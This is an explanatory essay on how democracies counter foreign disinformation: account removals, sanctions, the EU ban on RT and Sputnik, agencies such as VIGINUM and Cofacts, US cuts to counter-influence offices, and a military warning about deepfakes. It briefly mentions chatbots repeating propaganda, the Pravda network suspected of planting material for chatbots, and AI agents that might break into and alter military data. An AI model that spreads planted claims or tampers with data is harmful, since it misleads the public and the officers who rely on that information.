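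Platforms can act faster by removing accounts, but operators can replace them cheaply. In 2019 researchers at NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga spent €300 on fake likes, comments, views and followers. Four weeks later, about four-fifths were still online. The researchers then reported a sample of the fake accounts, and 95 per cent were still active after three weeks. The platforms have since improved their detection, and removal forces operators to rebuild their audiences. Removal works less well against state outlets that post propaganda in their own names. FDD's *Deepfakes on the Front Lines* (2026), a policy brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that X should find non-financial penalties for such accounts.

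Sanctions rarely end a campaign, but they make it harder for operators to pay foreign companies, travel or keep Western partners. The United States sanctioned Yevgeny Prigozhin in 2016 and indicted him in 2018 over the Internet Research Agency. American military hackers also cut off the agency's internet access around the day of the November 2018 midterm elections. Prigozhin nevertheless founded the Foundation to Battle Injustice in 2021, and chatbots were repeating its claims five years later.

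In March 2022, the EU banned broadcasts from the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. Economists who studied the ban's effect on Twitter found that posts by users who had interacted with the two outlets became less pro-Russian, but that other users partly made up for this by posting more. Critics object that a democracy should not decide which foreign broadcasters adults may watch. The EU's highest courts have so far accepted the ban as a temporary wartime measure.

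### Who watches for foreign campaigns?

Democracies have given this work to very different bodies. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, founded in 2021, belongs to the National Security and Defence Council, which the president chairs. Its position there helps it obtain military information and answer false claims quickly, but it also speaks for one side in a war. In July 2022 it published a list of foreigners who supposedly promoted Russian narratives, including an American senator and the political scientist John Mearsheimer. Their opinions were unwelcome in Kyiv but were not evidence that they worked for Russia. The centre later took the list down.

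France's VIGINUM, also founded in 2021, works under the prime minister's office but has a narrower task. It searches public data for campaigns that meet four conditions: a foreign actor is involved, the content is plainly false or misleading, the operators spread it artificially, and it threatens the country's fundamental interests. These conditions protect French citizens who merely agree with Moscow, but they also exclude campaigns that use true material or real supporters. An ethics committee supervises VIGINUM, and it cannot remove content. In February 2024 it published the first detailed report on the Pravda network, which other researchers later suspected of planting material for chatbots to pick up.

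Taiwan relies more on civic groups. Cofacts, which volunteers started in 2016, lets users forward a doubtful message to a chatbot on the messaging app LINE and receive answers written by volunteers. Researchers who compared Cofacts with two professional services found that it usually answered faster and was about as accurate. A civic group can also criticise the government, and people who distrust officials may still listen to it. But volunteers see only what users send them, cannot read intelligence reports and may lose interest between elections.

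The EU has had a team to respond to Russian disinformation since 2015. The team publishes a database of false claims, and its mistakes have led to political disputes. In 2018 it withdrew accusations against three Dutch media outlets after they sued, and the Dutch parliament called for the database to close. NATO's centre in Riga avoids some of these disputes because it mainly does research and training. Member states fund the centre, which sits outside the alliance's chain of command. Unlike the EU, it cannot impose sanctions.

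VIGINUM's approach seems the easiest to reconcile with free speech, because its staff must show both that a campaign's content is false and how the campaign spreads. No public evidence shows which of these bodies prevents the most harm. They mostly publish what they detect, and nobody knows how much they miss.

### The American cuts

The United States has dismantled much of its system for countering foreign influence operations. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress let its authority lapse, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut its successor in April 2025. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. That August, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced deep cuts to her office, including to its Foreign Malign Influence Center.

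The Trump administration's main justification was free speech. In an executive order on his first day back in office, Trump accused the previous government of censoring Americans under the guise of fighting misinformation. Rubio said the State Department office had spent millions to "actively silence and censor the voices of Americans". Bondi wanted to free agents for other work and prevent politically motivated prosecutions, while Gabbard called the intelligence centre redundant.

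The complaint about censorship had some basis. Officials had repeatedly pressed social media companies to remove posts by Americans, including posts about COVID-19. The Global Engagement Center had also given a grant to the Global Disinformation Index, which rated several conservative American outlets as likely sources of disinformation. The organisation said the grant paid for work abroad. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a case about the pressure on platforms because the plaintiffs had not shown that the pressure had harmed them. The court did not decide whether the government had broken the law.

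Critics reply that the cuts removed not only any abuses but also the ability to detect foreign campaigns. In October 2024 a video seemed to show someone tearing up ballots marked for Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. Local officials called it fake within hours, and the FBI and the intelligence agencies attributed it to Russian operatives the next day. With such a statement, officials can tell the public who made a video without requiring anyone to delete it. FDD wants the government to rebuild and expand all three offices.

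Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* quotes a former State Department intelligence official as saying that the United States was now "largely flying blind". The official added that analysts elsewhere in the government had become less likely to report foreign campaigns because they could see that doing so would not help their careers. This is one anonymous critic's account, and most of the offices' work was secret, so outsiders cannot measure the loss. But the free-speech argument applies mainly to pressure on platforms and to funding groups that rate American media. Congress could forbid both and still pay analysts to identify foreign operators.

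### A warning from special operations

In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned a symposium in Honolulu that AI forgeries were undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information. He feared this would make it harder for the United States to unite people behind deterring or resisting an attack. He said that his own staff had made deepfakes as pranks, and that people outside the inner circle probably could not have told they were fake. Bradley's command has asked for deepfake tools, so it may add to the problem he described.

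Bradley proposed two safeguards, according to Defense One. The first was to expose hostile acts early and credibly, as the United States and Britain tried to do in 2022. The cuts have weakened the offices that used to expose foreign influence campaigns. The second was to protect military data from AI agents that might break in and alter it. He said the Pentagon and other departments were working on this, but did not explain how.

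The value of that protection depends on how armies now use their data. Bradley credited closely shared intelligence with the rescue of an F-15 pilot behind enemy lines that April. An intelligence official at the same event described a common picture that combines dozens or even thousands of sources and updates every 15 minutes. If an intruder adds a false enemy battalion to such a picture, every headquarters may see it within 15 minutes, and officers who call one another to check will all report the same thing. They need at least one source outside the shared system, such as a patrol sent to look.
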